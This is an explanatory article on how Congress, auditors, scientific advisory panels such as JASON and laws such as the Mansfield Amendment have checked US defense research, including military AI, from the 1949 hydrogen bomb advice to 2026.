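# External oversight of military AI research: what past arrangements for checking defense science achieved

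## How defense research is funded and who can check it from outside

External oversight of defense research is the scrutiny of a research program by people who do not answer to those who run it. In the United States, these people have included members of Congress and their auditors, panels of scientists, weapons testers, university committees, judges and, more recently, the companies that sell the military its software. In an early example, a committee of scientists advised the government in 1949 against a crash program to build a hydrogen bomb. Many of today's disputes concern military-relevant artificial intelligence (AI) research, meaning AI work that a defense ministry pays for or civilian AI work whose results have clear military uses.

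The US defense ministry is the Department of Defense (DoD), also called the Pentagon and, since September 2025, the Department of War. What an outsider can do about one of its research programs depends a good deal on where the program's money comes from and who must approve spending it.

### How a project gets its money

The Pentagon accounted for half of all federal research and development money in fiscal year 2024, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) on research spending. In fiscal 2025, Congress provided $143.7 billion for the budget category "research, development, test and evaluation."

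Budget documents classify this money by type of work, under codes from 6.1 to 6.8. Basic research (6.1) seeks knowledge without a specific weapon in mind. Applied research (6.2) applies that knowledge to a military need, and advanced technology development (6.3) tests it in early hardware or software. These three make up the "science and technology" budget, which came to $18.9 billion in fiscal 2025, or 13 percent of the total. Code 6.4 covers prototypes, 6.5 covers the full development of a system, 6.6 covers management and support, and 6.8 is a small category for software pilots. The largest share, 37 percent, went to 6.7, which pays mainly for upgrades to systems already in service or approved for production.

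Research in the everyday sense makes up roughly an eighth of the military research budget. The budget codes can also mislead. An earlier edition of the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2024) listed classified research under 6.7, alongside routine upgrades. AI has no code of its own, and AI work is funded through many lines besides the software category, for which the Pentagon proposed only $391 million in 2025, according to NCSES's *Department of Defense, total obligational authority for research, development, test, and evaluation*. Toh and Ayoub (2026), in *The Business of Military AI*, found it difficult to say what share of the defense budget goes to AI, partly because AI is a component of so many other systems.

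A program to teach drones to recognize vehicles might begin when a manager at DARPA, the Pentagon's agency for high-risk research, wins approval for the idea inside the agency. The Pentagon puts it into a "program element", the budget line for a particular activity, and sends its full budget request to Congress. If Congress provides the money, DARPA invites proposals, and universities, companies and government laboratories compete for the work. If the Air Force likes the results, it may continue the project with its own funds under budget categories 6.4 or 6.5. An outsider could ask questions at any of these points, but few people examine the early ones, which involve small sums inside large budget lines.

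Universities matter most at the earliest stage of research. They received nearly half of the Pentagon's basic research money in fiscal 2022, and the Pentagon supplied 46 percent of federal funds for university research in computer and information sciences. A university's own rules can therefore constrain early work but will rarely apply to a weapon that a contractor develops. Commercial AI companies are the newest group doing defense research. Toh and Ayoub report that in July 2025 the Pentagon engaged OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google to prototype AI agents based on their models. At a May 2026 hearing, recorded in the Senate Armed Services Committee's *To Receive Testimony on the Science and Technology Priorities* (2026), Senator Elissa Slotkin said that private firms lead this field and that the Pentagon has to manage them without controlling what happens inside them.

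At the same hearing, Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, testified that DARPA, the Pentagon's digital and AI office and its center for test resources now all report to him. His office also has the legal duty to oversee the department's research portfolios. The people who build the technology and those who check it internally therefore answer to the same official, which leaves more oversight for outsiders to do.

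### The two yearly acts

Congress handles defense in two steps. The first is authorization, through the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), which the armed services committees of the House and Senate draft. The act sets policy, creates offices and imposes restrictions, but supplies no money. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2025) on the NDAA reports that Congress has enacted one for 64 consecutive fiscal years, and the act for fiscal 2025 ran to 794 pages. Because it is enacted every year, the NDAA is a convenient place for rules on military AI. Both committees hold hearings, but the full Senate committee generally goes through its draft in closed session.

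The appropriations committees, which are separate from the committees that authorize defense programs, write the bills that supply the money. Their reports also give agencies guidance and directives, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2024) on appropriations. Report language does not bind an agency by itself, but officials who ignore it will face the same committee the following year.

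The defense budget is supposed to go from a request in early February to a finished law by October 1, but in practice the schedule slips. If no appropriation is ready, Congress passes a continuing resolution, which usually continues funding at about the previous rate. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* notes that the military operated under one for all of fiscal 2025, the first time this had happened for an entire year. The 2027 authorization act was also late. Cooper and Burke (2026), in *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*, were still comparing a House bill with a Senate committee's version in mid-October, two weeks into the fiscal year the act was to govern.

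Some defense money now bypasses the annual appropriations process. A 2025 budget law provided $156.2 billion for defense, available until September 2029, and the Pentagon indicated that $37 billion of it was for research and development. Senate appropriators object that one-time money disrupts military planning by making programs less stable. It also weakens oversight, because the Pentagon does not have to ask Congress for the money again each year.

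### What outsiders can do

The strongest tool is the funding limitation, a clause in a law that forbids spending money on a stated activity. Congress can use it without the agency's cooperation or agreement about the science. Its reach depends on its wording. A clause that covers "funds made available by this act" does not restrict other money, and it normally expires at the end of the fiscal year unless Congress repeats it or words it to last longer.

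Congress more often asks for information. It can hold hearings, demand reports, or make an agency give notice and wait before acting. It can also pressure officials to comply. Field (2026), in *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA*, describes a Senate bill that contains many reporting requirements and restricts officials' travel until they meet set objectives. But agencies have to report only what the law specifies. The fiscal 2026 NDAA told the Pentagon to set up a steering committee on advanced AI by April 1, 2026, but did not require it to tell Congress that it had done so. Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026), in *The NDAA*, found no public material by June 30 showing whether the committee existed. Senator Jim Banks had already written to the secretary of defense to ask for a briefing.

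Congress relies on the Government Accountability Office (GAO) to audit federal agencies. GAO has a legal right to agency records, and its head serves a single 15-year term, so neither the Pentagon nor a temporary majority in Congress can easily pressure it. It can recommend changes but cannot order them. It usually compares what an agency has done with what the agency promised or the law requires, and in 2026 it applied that method to military AI. Such audits are good at finding a missing inventory or a skipped procedure, but auditors mostly leave it to others to judge whether a line of research is wise.

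Scientists can examine defense research by serving on advisory panels. The Federal Advisory Committee Act of 1972 governs most panels that include members from outside the federal government. *The Federal Advisory Committee Act (FACA)* (Stuessy and Marchsteiner, 2024) lists the act's requirements: a charter, a membership "fairly balanced" in its points of view, 15 days' notice of meetings, detailed minutes, and meetings open to the public unless one of ten legal exemptions applies. Subcommittees that report only to a parent committee are not covered, and in 2020 GAO found that some committees had not followed the rules on minutes. Advice given under the act is not binding. The president must tell Congress how he proposes to act on a presidential committee's public recommendations, or why he will not act, but an agency that sets up its own panel has no such duty.

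The act also does little to protect independence, since the official who receives the advice often picks the advisers. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth dismissed dozens of members of Pentagon advisory boards, as the Latin Times' *Hegseth Fires Pentagon Advisory Board Members* reported. In January 2026 he ordered the merger of the Defense Science Board and the Defense Innovation Board, which the Department of War's *War Department Boards Merge to Form New Science, Technology and Innovation Board* (2026) described as a way to fix slow and overlapping advice. He then approved 33 appointments to the new board, according to the department. New administrations commonly review such boards, and a merged board may well work faster, but its members owe their seats to the secretary they advise.

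Courts can intervene only when someone with a legal injury sues, and judges tend to defer to the executive on military matters. Universities and suppliers can refuse the work or attach conditions to it without needing a majority in Congress. But they control only what they provide, and the Pentagon can look for another provider.

### Who may look

Classification limits who can use any of these instruments. Ordinary classified information is open to people who hold a clearance and need the information for their work. A special access program adds further controls and admits only people approved by name.

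The Federation of American Scientists (FAS) describes three levels of secrecy for special access programs. Officials may admit that an acknowledged program exists. The existence of an unacknowledged program is secret, but the Pentagon must still report it to Congress. Only eight senior members of the defense committees may hear about a waived program, the most sensitive kind.

The statute in govinfo's *Title 10—Armed Forces* bars the Pentagon from starting a special access program until 30 days after it notifies the defense committees. This gives Congress a chance to object before the work begins, which is rare in defense research. The statute also provides for yearly reports on each program's cost and milestones, but a note in the same text lists those reports among the requirements that ended after 2021. The secretary of defense may, case by case, withhold details from the full committees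 if he gives them to each committee's chairman and senior minority member. A parallel law covers secret programs under what the Pentagon calls alternative compensatory control measures. For these programs, according to PolicyRisk, the secretary may skip the 30-day wait to avoid exceptionally grave harm to national security, but must then notify the committees within ten days.

Eight legislators who cannot consult an outside physicist or programmer have authority but not much expertise. AI adds commercial secrecy to official secrecy. Toh and Ayoub point out that the military keeps its AI inventories secret, and that the Pentagon itself may lack the data to judge how well its systems perform because many of them are proprietary.

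### Six tests and four outcomes

An oversight arrangement can achieve very little even if it looks strong in law. We can use the questions below to compare arrangements as different as a Senate vote and a supplier's contract.

| Test | Question |
| --- | --- |
| Access to information | Could the overseers see the research itself, or only what its managers chose to show them? |
| Technical expertise | Could they judge the technical claims without relying on the program's own staff? |
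| Independence | Could the people under scrutiny appoint, pay or dismiss them? |
| Power to change a decision | Could they block or alter the work, or did someone else have to act on their advice? |
| Timing | Did they act while the decision was still open? |
| Durability | Did the arrangement survive a change of leadership, a new budget or a new threat? |

Few arrangements do well on all six tests, partly because some of the tests conflict. The agency that runs a secret program usually decides who gets access to it, so reviewers with access tend to be less independent. Experts also tend to be less independent, since the people who understand a weapon best have often worked on it or hope to. Power may be informal, since a panel with no legal authority can still decide the matter if a president or a committee chairman trusts it.

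A program counts as stopped only if the work itself ends, not just the office or the name. It counts as altered if the work continues with a changed aim, method or limit on use. Often the overseers produce a document and the program carries on as before, and such a program counts only as reported on. Research counts as displaced if it is restricted and then moves to another sponsor, institution or budget that the restriction doesn't cover. Displacement is the easiest outcome to miss, because to overseers it looks exactly like a program that has stopped. One case can have two outcomes if part of a program ends and the rest moves.

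### Why cause is hard to establish

A program's outcome alone doesn't show whether outside critics influenced it. Programs also end because they cost too much, because they fail, or because a new administration wants something else. The Army began developing augmented-reality headsets for its soldiers in 2018 and later gave Microsoft a contract worth up to $22 billion to produce them. Toh and Ayoub report that the partnership produced no effective prototype and that the Army reassigned the contract to Anduril, a maker of autonomous systems. Anyone who had criticized the project beforehand could claim credit for the reassignment, but the lack of an effective prototype would explain it equally well.

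The opposite mistake is to miss an effect that oversight did have. A manager who expects a hostile hearing may never propose a project, which leaves no proposal in the archives. Congress also sometimes bans work that officials had already given up, so full compliance with a ban doesn't prove that the ban stopped the work. The known cases are a skewed sample too, because a dispute inside a waived program may never become public.

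The best evidence that oversight caused a change is a document from the time in which the person who made the decision explains why. A similar program that escaped the restriction can serve as a rough comparison, and where the staff, money and code went afterward will show whether the work moved. Without any of these, one can say only that the change came after the oversight.

### What differs for AI

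Most of the instruments above depend on the government paying for the research, which lets it attach terms to the money. But private investors pay for most of the work on frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. A limit on Pentagon research funds does not apply to a model that a company trained with its own money and later sold to the military. The Pentagon also plans to rely on private investment. At the May 2026 hearing, an Army official said that the service would draw on heavy commercial investment in areas such as autonomy, and that it had cut its request for basic research.

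The product is also software. Congress can refuse to pay for the factory that a bomber needs, but an office that has a model's files can copy them to another office at almost no cost. The second office can then adapt the model to a purpose that no reviewer considered. Displacement may take an afternoon, whereas for a laboratory it might mean moving people and equipment.

Assessors also have to keep up with rapid change. Michael told the senators that 1.4 million of the department's 3 million people had used its new generative AI platform within a few months, up from 80,000 users of such tools before. The fiscal 2026 NDAA gave the Pentagon until June 2027 to write a standard framework for assessing AI models, and until January 2028 to assess its major systems. Basumallik and colleagues note that companies release new frontier models many times a year. They also note that the definition of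 a major system excludes any system with fewer than 500 users a year in the department, and any system that is used only for research, development or testing and is not yet in operational use. They suggest that some of the most powerful systems may have only a handful of users.

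## Expert advisory panels: from the hydrogen bomb to JASON

The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 put American nuclear weapons research under a civilian Atomic Energy Commission and created a panel of outside scientists, the General Advisory Committee, to give the commission technical advice. The president appointed the nine members, all of whom had led wartime scientific or technical projects, and few later panels have known as much about the work they reviewed. Their elected chairman, J. Robert Oppenheimer, had directed the Los Alamos laboratory when it built the first atomic bomb.

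### The hydrogen bomb advice of 1949

In September 1949 President Truman announced that the Soviet Union had exploded an atomic bomb. The physicist Edward Teller and Senator Brien McMahon, who chaired the congressional Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, wanted to respond with a crash program for a far larger weapon, the hydrogen bomb or "Super". It would use an atomic bomb to ignite fusion in deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen. York (1975) writes in *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb* that theorists had worked on the idea for seven years, at low priority and without practical result.

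The commission called a special meeting of the committee for October 29 and 30 to ask whether the country would use such a weapon and how its military value would compare with that of atomic bombs. Eight of the nine members attended. They questioned the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the diplomat George Kennan, intelligence staff and other physicists.

The General Advisory Committee (1949) wanted more production of bomb material, more work on battlefield atomic weapons, and a test of "boosting", which uses a little fusion fuel to make an atomic bomb more efficient. The members thought that only a full test could settle whether a design for the Super worked, but that a concerted effort had a "better than even chance" of producing the weapon within five years. As York points out, that estimate could hardly have been more favorable given what anyone knew in 1949, though critics later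 accused Oppenheimer of exaggerating the difficulties to hide a moral objection.

The members objected to the weapon's purpose. Once designers had solved the ignition problem, they could make the explosion larger by adding cheap deuterium, limited only by the size of bomb an aircraft or ship could carry. A bomb that devastated hundreds of square miles would have no target smaller than a city and its people. All eight members opposed an all-out effort to build it, but they disagreed about how firmly the United States should renounce the weapon and explained their reasons in two annexes.

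Six members, including Oppenheimer, signed the majority annex, which called for an unconditional commitment not to build the weapon and said that "a super bomb should never be produced". They argued that an American program would not deter a Soviet one, and that if the Soviet Union built and used the weapon, the United States could retaliate with comparable effect using its existing atomic bombs. They also argued that restraint would set an example that might limit future wars. Enrico Fermi and I. I. Rabi, who signed the minority annex, called the weapon "necessarily an evil thing considered in any light", but they linked American restraint to an invitation to other countries to make the same pledge. They thought the United States would very probably detect another country's test even without inspectors.

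The argument about retaliation mattered most, because it meant the United States could safely follow the advice even if Moscow cheated. The majority's timetable was weaker, since its members doubted that the Soviet Union would produce a Super within a decade, but Soviet scientists tested a two-stage hydrogen bomb in 1955. Nobody knows how quickly they would have developed it if the United States had held back.

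### Heard and rejected

In November the Atomic Energy Commission soon forwarded the committee's report to Truman with a memorandum, *Development of a “Super” Bomb* (1949). The commissioners normally decided on new weapons themselves but thought this one too important to decide alone. Three of the five advised against going ahead. The other two, Gordon Dean and Lewis Strauss, wanted to approach Moscow secretly first and develop the bomb if that failed. Dean argued that a public renunciation would give the Soviet Union a potential monopoly.

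The Joint Chiefs replied that the scientists had no business suggesting strategy, according to the encyclopedia entry *H-Bomb, Decision to Build*. The complaint was weak because the commission had asked the scientists about military worth. Truman then appointed three officials to advise him: the commission's chairman, David Lilienthal, who opposed the bomb, Defense Secretary Louis Johnson, who favored it, and Secretary of State Dean Acheson, who was undecided. Johnson sent the Joint Chiefs' recommendation to Truman without showing it to the other two, according to Oxford University Press. Truman had already made up his mind when the three met him on January 31, 1950, in a meeting that Lilienthal timed at seven minutes.

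That day, Truman (1950) told the public in *Statement by the President on the Hydrogen Bomb* that work on the weapon would continue. The committee had asked him to declassify enough for a real public explanation, but he asked officials to release no further information about it, according to the archive entry *Page 4 from Truman. Papers of Harry S Truman* (2023). In March he secretly ordered an all-out effort, and in November 1952 the United States set off a ten-megaton device in the Pacific.

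On the evidence, the president heard the panel's advice and rejected it, which is not in itself a failure of oversight. The panel had access and expertise, and it reported while the decision was still open. Its strongest supporter in government sat on the president's committee of three. Johnson's private channel was unfair to Lilienthal and Acheson, but it probably didn't decide the matter. Truman complained that the military was "blitzing" him, yet History Today's *The Development of the Hydrogen Bomb* concludes that he had little real doubt about what he would do. More oversight by Congress would not have helped the scientists either, because McMahon's committee was pressing for the bomb, and the commissioners warned Truman that the committee might act within weeks.

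The advisory arrangement did fail in 1954, when the commission, now chaired by Strauss, held a hearing on Oppenheimer's loyalty and character after suspending his security clearance. Milestone Documents' *General Advisory Committee Report on the Building of the H-Bomb* notes that he had already dropped his opposition after a design breakthrough in 1951 made the bomb clearly feasible. At the hearing, the commission's lawyer confronted him with the annex he had signed five years before. Time's *The Oppenheimer Case* printed the exchange, in which Oppenheimer conceded that the annex opposed the program itself and not only a crash effort. Polenberg's *In the Matter of J. Robert Oppenheimer* (2002) records Rabi's testimony that a government that no longer wanted a consultant's advice could simply stop consulting him.

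The Atomic Energy Commission revoked Oppenheimer's clearance by four votes to one. The majority cited his character and associations, not his advice on the hydrogen bomb. But the lawyer had spent hours on that advice, and other advisers could infer that unwelcome advice might put their own clearances at risk. The Energy Department voided the decision in 2022, decades after Oppenheimer's death.

### The president's own scientists

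After the Soviet Union launched the Sputnik satellite in 1957, President Eisenhower brought a panel of scientists, the President's Science Advisory Committee, into the White House. It could comment on Pentagon programs without going through the Pentagon, and Eisenhower valued it as a check on what the armed services told him.

The arrangement depended on the president wanting such a check. In 1969 several scientists who had advised earlier presidents testified against President Nixon's Safeguard missile defense system, which survived in the Senate by a single vote. The same year the physicist Richard Garwin, a member of the committee, led a White House panel that recommended ending government funding for a supersonic airliner. The White House kept the report confidential and continued to support the project. Garwin then testified against the aircraft before Congress, using public information,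 and Congress ended the funding in 1971.

Nixon abolished the committee in 1973. His aides resented advisers who opposed the president in public, but he was also reorganizing the White House staff, so the disputes may not fully explain his decision. The airliner is one of the few programs that ended after a scientific panel told the government to stop it. But it was Congress that ended it, for reasons that included cost and noise, and without having seen the panel's report.

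### How JASON works

JASON has outlasted the White House committee by half a century. About 20 physicists formed the group in January 1960 to advise on nuclear matters, and it has always worked as a contractor. Finkbeiner (2011) describes its rules in *JASON past, present, and future*. JASON's leadership invites new members, who can stay as long as they like unless the leadership asks them to leave. All members hold top-secret clearances. They meet for six weeks each summer in California to work on government agencies' questions, which have to be specific and technical. JASON does not advise on policy, so it would have assessed whether the Super could work but would never have written the annexes of 1949.

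MITRE, a nonprofit research corporation, manages JASON's contract, secure offices and paperwork. The agency that orders a study receives the report and decides whether to release it. Between half and three-quarters of the studies are classified.

JASON does not formally track what happens to its advice, and most of the success stories come from people friendly to it. Finkbeiner reports that the Pentagon's research chief ended an Army program for an electrically powered "rail gun" after JASON found that the gun could not be made small enough to fit a tank. A former State Department official paid JASON $20,000 to examine a proposed "hafnium bomb", a grenade-sized device with the power of a small nuclear weapon. JASON found fatal flaws and Congress soon ended the program, according to *JASON and the Bureaucrats*, an article from the watchdog group POGO. In 1995 a JASON study concluded that the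 United States could judge its nuclear weapons reliable without exploding any, which allowed the Clinton administration to sign the test ban treaty.

The skeptics have less evidence. A former intelligence official told Defense News about coming across only one JASON study in more than ten years, and its findings "didn't really represent reality". But in each of the good cases, someone in power had to make a decision that a technical fact could settle. JASON has much less to offer when officials disagree about whether a weapon is wise.

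### The 2017 study of AI

In 2016 the Pentagon's research office asked JASON about artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine able to do any intellectual task that a person can. In setting the study's terms, the office stated its own view that "we must develop the science base" for such machines, then asked four yes-or-no questions about progress toward them.

JASON's *Perspectives on Research in Artificial Intelligence and Artificial General Intelligence* (2017) may have disappointed its sponsor. JASON's members concluded that AI was advancing quickly, but one task at a time. They advised the Pentagon to keep its spending on AGI "modest", because AGI research was not advancing rapidly, and to put more into AI that assists people. They expected deep learning, the training of large neural networks on large amounts of data, to affect AGI "only modestly". They wrote that most computer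 scientists thought talk of an existential threat was "at best uninformed".

That forecast was badly wrong. Within about six years, companies had scaled up deep learning into general-purpose models that could write, program and reason across subjects. The Pentagon now buys such models for its own staff.

JASON's engineering advice has lasted much better. Its members found neural networks weak on what they called the "ilities", among them reliability, verifiability and resistance to attack. The networks fail in ways that people have little intuition for, so JASON told the Pentagon to test them beyond the limits of expected behavior. It also observed that only large organizations with big datasets and many processors could do the most advanced research. Nearly ten years later, the Pentagon is still writing the standard framework that Congress ordered for assessing AI models.

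The study was also narrower than its title suggests. It covered unclassified basic research, and most of the briefers came from universities. JASON heard nothing about the Pentagon's own development programs, so the study could not serve as a check on them. The members' independence kept them from flattering the sponsor, but it could not protect them from an error that most of the experts they consulted shared. The field moves so fast that a panel would have to return to the question every year or so, and a sponsor would have to pay for each new study.

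### The attempt to end JASON in 2019

JASON had already survived one break with a sponsor. In 2002 DARPA, which then managed JASON's contract, told the group to admit three people DARPA had chosen. JASON refused, and DARPA ended their relationship of about 40 years. According to the Nautilus Institute, the Defense Department at the time supplied $1.5 million of JASON's yearly budget, and the Energy Department and other agencies supplied $2.25 million. Within months, the office above DARPA took over the contract.

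In 2019 the threat came from that office, as Aftergood (2019) explains in *Pentagon Cancels Contract for JASON Advisory Panel*. JASON worked under a five-year umbrella contract, through which any federal agency could order a study. The contract ran out on March 31, 2019, and the Pentagon had been taking bids for a new one since November. On March 28 it canceled the competition. In a letter to MITRE, quoted in Defense One's *The Pentagon Is Killing a Key Independent-Research Program*, the Pentagon wrote that it did so because the research office now needed only one study. Officials could therefore say they had not terminated anything. But without the umbrella contract other agencies had no way to order studies, and a single study could not support a group that produced 10 to 15 a year.

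Representative Jim Cooper made the matter public at a hearing on April 9, when he asked the head of the National Nuclear Security Administration whether she knew about it. Her agency, the part of the Energy Department responsible for nuclear warheads, had JASON studies under way. On April 25 it offered the group a stopgap contract, which would run for eight months from June 1, according to Physics World's *Last-minute intervention saves JASON government advisory panel from closure* (2019). In May, members of both parties in the House and Senate wrote to the acting defense secretary asking for a permanent solution.

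Congress then required the Pentagon to keep an arrangement with JASON, in the defense authorization act for fiscal 2020. The House had proposed the clause and the Senate accepted a modified version, according to the U.S. Congress' *Conference report to Accompany S. 1790* (2019). The House and Senate negotiators expected other agencies to be able to use the contract as before. Congress assigned the arrangement to the Pentagon's acquisition office instead of its research office. It also required 180 days' notice before any termination, as the American Institute of Physics reported. The Pentagon complied but asked for no JASON money in its next budget, and the House had to add $3 million for overhead, according to FAS's *JASON Abides* (2020).

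It is still unclear why the Pentagon wanted to get rid of JASON. It said it wanted to save money, but the program cost about $7 million a year, an amount the Pentagon spent every six minutes by POGO's calculation. Steven Aftergood of the Federation of American Scientists suspected that JASON's disagreements with government policy played a part. No document from the time confirms this, and indifference would explain the facts nearly as well. The reasons JASON survived are much clearer. It had other customers with unfinished studies and friends in Congress who had used its reports.

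JASON is still active in 2026, with about 70 members. In March the Pentagon raised the spending ceiling on its contract and placed a one-year support order worth up to $7 million, running through February 2027. The contracting database HigherGov (2026) lists the research under secretary's office as the funding source, so JASON again depends on the office that tried to drop it. In May the Pentagon began looking for an organization to manage the group after MITRE's contract expired in August. The notice, Washington Headquarters Services' *Sources Sought for JASON Recompete*, limits bidding to research centers affiliated with universities or funded by the government, citing "the need for unbiased research".

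### Boards that the secretary appoints

The Pentagon's in-house boards are less independent than JASON, but they can be closer to decisions. The Defense Innovation Board, which the Pentagon set up in 2016 to bring in ideas from the technology industry, had more effect on AI policy than JASON did. In 2019 it proposed ethical principles for military AI, and in February 2020 the Pentagon adopted principles that closely followed them. Under the adopted principles, AI should be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. Governable means, among other things, that people can switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways.

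A board can do this when a secretary wants its advice, and the result lasts as long as later secretaries want it. The Pentagon's January 2026 AI strategy does not mention the principles (Washington Technology, *New Pentagon science-and-innovation board arrives as administration cuts research funding*, 2026).

The boards themselves have been just as easy to remove. Late in 2020 the outgoing Trump administration replaced members of some boards with political allies. Early in 2021 the new defense secretary, Lloyd Austin, suspended most of the Pentagon's advisory boards and dismissed hundreds of members, including many who had not been accused of anything. The Innovation Board and the older Defense Science Board both stopped work while he reviewed them. Pete Hegseth's dismissals in 2025 and his merger of those two boards in January 2026 were the second clearance in five years. The merger may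 have been a late decision, since the Pentagon had signed a $16.3 million support contract for Defense Science Board studies only four months earlier. Advisers outside the Pentagon have also been removed. *The U.S. relied on these science advisers* (Riddle, 2026) reports that the government has dismissed hundreds of scientific experts since President Trump returned to office.

The merged board, the Science, Technology and Innovation Board, reports to the under secretary for research and engineering, according to Wikipedia's *Science, Technology, and Innovation Board*. The under secretary, Emil Michael, also runs much of the research the board might criticize. The Department of War wants "one voice for innovation" instead of competing recommendations, which is a loss for oversight. When Truman received two annexes and a split vote of the commissioners in 1949, he could see exactly where informed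 people disagreed.

The Air Force still has its own Scientific Advisory Board. In August 2026 the board gained a new vice chair, who leads work on theater defense at the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory (Johns Hopkins APL, 2026). The vice chair can offer expert advice from that work, but the laboratory depends on defense contracts, so it is not a disinterested party.

### The case for confidential advice, and against it

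Nearly all of this advice was secret when the scientists gave it, and the defenders of secrecy have a serious argument. Outsiders cannot judge a classified program without seeing it, and officials will not show it to people who may describe it in public. Small groups of government scientists who work in secret can also lose touch with reality, because no journal reviews their results. JASON's members consider catching this their main use. Officials told Finkbeiner that they turn to JASON when they suspect their own advisory board is too polite to say a technology won't work. They might ask less often if JASON's answers were made public.

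However, the sponsor chooses the question, owns the report and can decline to renew the contract. Program managers may ask JASON for help in ending projects they doubt, but they do not have to ask about projects they are determined to continue. Secrecy also extends well beyond what security requires. The Agriculture Department refused to release an unclassified JASON report on estimating crop production, saying it was part of internal deliberations. DARPA withheld another unclassified report, on "counterspace", partly for the same reason. Garwin's panel on the supersonic transport was another case of secrecy where there were no military secrets to protect.

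An adviser who disagrees with the sponsor can go public, as Garwin did and as a member of a missile-defense software panel did in 1985. This can work, but probably only once, because few officials will confide in that adviser again.

The better remedy is to have someone besides the sponsor read the report, because candor requires only that the advice be kept from the public. Finkbeiner reports that Congress has sometimes barred further money for a nuclear stockpile program until JASON had reviewed it. The 2020 act ordered JASON studies of electronic warfare and of a replacement warhead. In those cases the sponsor could not avoid the question, and the scientists kept their access to secrets. Congress could attach the same condition to a classified AI program without disclosing anything about it to the public.

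## Two laws that restricted research itself: the Mansfield Amendment and the ban on low-yield warhead work

Congress can also forbid research outright, without a panel's advice or the president's agreement. The Mansfield Amendment of 1969 barred the Pentagon from paying for research with no clear military use, and a 1993 law barred work that might lead to low-yield nuclear warheads. Whether the 1969 law allowed a project depended on its purpose, which the agency running it could state itself, while the 1993 law set a limit based on the weapon's explosive yield.

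### The Mansfield Amendment

Mike Mansfield, the Senate majority leader, thought the military paid for too much of the country's university science. He wanted civilian agencies, chiefly the National Science Foundation (NSF), to take over funding research that had no particular military use. Many people shared his concern during the Vietnam War, when protesters were demanding changes at MIT's military laboratories. In November 1969 his proposal became Section 203 of the military authorization act for fiscal 1970 (Public Law 91-121). It barred the Pentagon from using money authorized by the act for any research project or study without "a direct and apparent relationship to a specific military function or operation."

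In December the deputy secretary of defense ordered every project manager to write a statement explaining how the work met this test, and told the services to end any project that failed it. Mansfield asked the government's auditors to look into the review. Their report, GAO's *Implementation of 1970 Defense Procurement Authorization Act*, quotes no common criteria for the test because nobody had set any. An official in the Pentagon's research office told the auditors he thought there shouldn't be any.

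| Agency | Projects reviewed | Projects dropped | Share dropped |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Army | 1,579 | 64 | 4.1% |
| Navy | 2,493 | 219 | 8.8% |
| Air Force | 1,896 | 151 | 8.0% |
| ARPA | 403 | 0 | 0% |
| Defense Atomic Support Agency | 258 | 0 | 0% |

The services dropped 434 of about 6,600 projects. Only 220 of the dropped projects had fiscal 1970 money, which came to $8.8 million, or about 2 percent of the $379 million available for basic research. Most of the $8.8 million had already gone to the projects or was paying for work in the services' own laboratories, so the Pentagon canceled just $2.2 million of planned spending. These figures understate the effect somewhat, because the services usually paid for a project one year at a time. The 72 Air Force projects that lost current money had received nearly $19 million in earlier years, and many would probably have received more.

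Some projects were easy to give up. The Air Force dropped a study of whistling swans, which it had justified by the risk of collisions with aircraft. The Navy dropped 14 years of work on preventing tooth decay through diet, because most sailors did not serve long enough to benefit. Other decisions depended on who was reviewing. The first two levels of Navy reviewers rejected five of 200 general physics projects, but the chief of naval research ended up rejecting 47. A special Air Force team rejected 88 astronomy projects, but a senior official reinstated 73 of them, reasoning that the team's members came from other fields and did not see the projects' uses.

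Military officials told GAO that nearly any project could be made to look relevant "by use of the proper phrases." The Navy's review form had a category for projects whose title or stated objectives failed the Mansfield Amendment's relevance test but could be rewritten to pass. The amendment therefore led to many new project descriptions and a modest number of cancellations. Still, one senior official found the review useful because top managers had never before looked closely at the research they were paying for.

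Some of the dropped work moved elsewhere. NSF's budget request for the next year included extra money to take over good projects that the Pentagon and other agencies had stopped funding. Mansfield wanted the work to move, whereas in most cases in this history such a move counts against the overseers.

The Mansfield Amendment's strict wording lasted one year. The authorization act for fiscal 1971 (Public Law 91-441) required only that research have, in the opinion of the secretary of defense, a "potential relationship" to a military function. Few if any projects in physics or computing would seem to fail that test. But about twenty years later, according to GAO's *Defense Research*, the Pentagon was still choosing among university proposals by their relevance as well as their scientific merit.

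### What happened to ARPA's money for AI

ARPA was the main supporter of American AI research in the 1960s. Most of its AI money went to a few centers, above all MIT, Stanford and Carnegie Mellon, which could spend it with few specific objectives. Accounts of the field often name the Mansfield Amendment as one reason this freedom ended. The National Research Council's *Funding a Revolution* (1999) says that after the amendment ARPA's managers had to justify AI research by its immediate military use, and that the law quickly reduced some of the military's support for basic research.

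However, the law did not close any ARPA projects in 1970. The agency's director, Eberhardt Rechtin, told a House committee that he and his deputy had already reviewed everything in late 1967 and early 1968 and turned the agency toward defense. Section 203 added paperwork, since "we had to make it a matter of written record by project." The auditors were not convinced that all 403 projects belonged at ARPA. They singled out a $9.6 million effort at two universities to build computer tools for behavioral scientists, which they thought might suit NSF better. ARPA believed that a project's military function would be obvious if a manager described the project clearly.

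Other changes were affecting AI research at the same time. The computer scientist Lawrence Roberts took over ARPA's computing office in 1969 and gave AI a formal program with its own budget line, which brought closer scrutiny regardless of the law. Inflation also reduced ARPA's budget in real terms. The total was still about $200 million in fiscal 1976, roughly the same as at the start of the decade, while consumer prices had risen by more than half since 1969.

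Some of the research disappointed its funders. In 1971 Roberts started a five-year, $3-million-a-year program to make computers understand continuous speech. He wanted a vocabulary of 10,000 words, but his advisers persuaded him to accept 1,000. A Carnegie Mellon system called HARPY came closest to the goals and may have exceeded them, but nobody had fully settled in advance how to run the tests. Some ARPA managers concluded that the program had failed, and the agency dropped the planned second phase.

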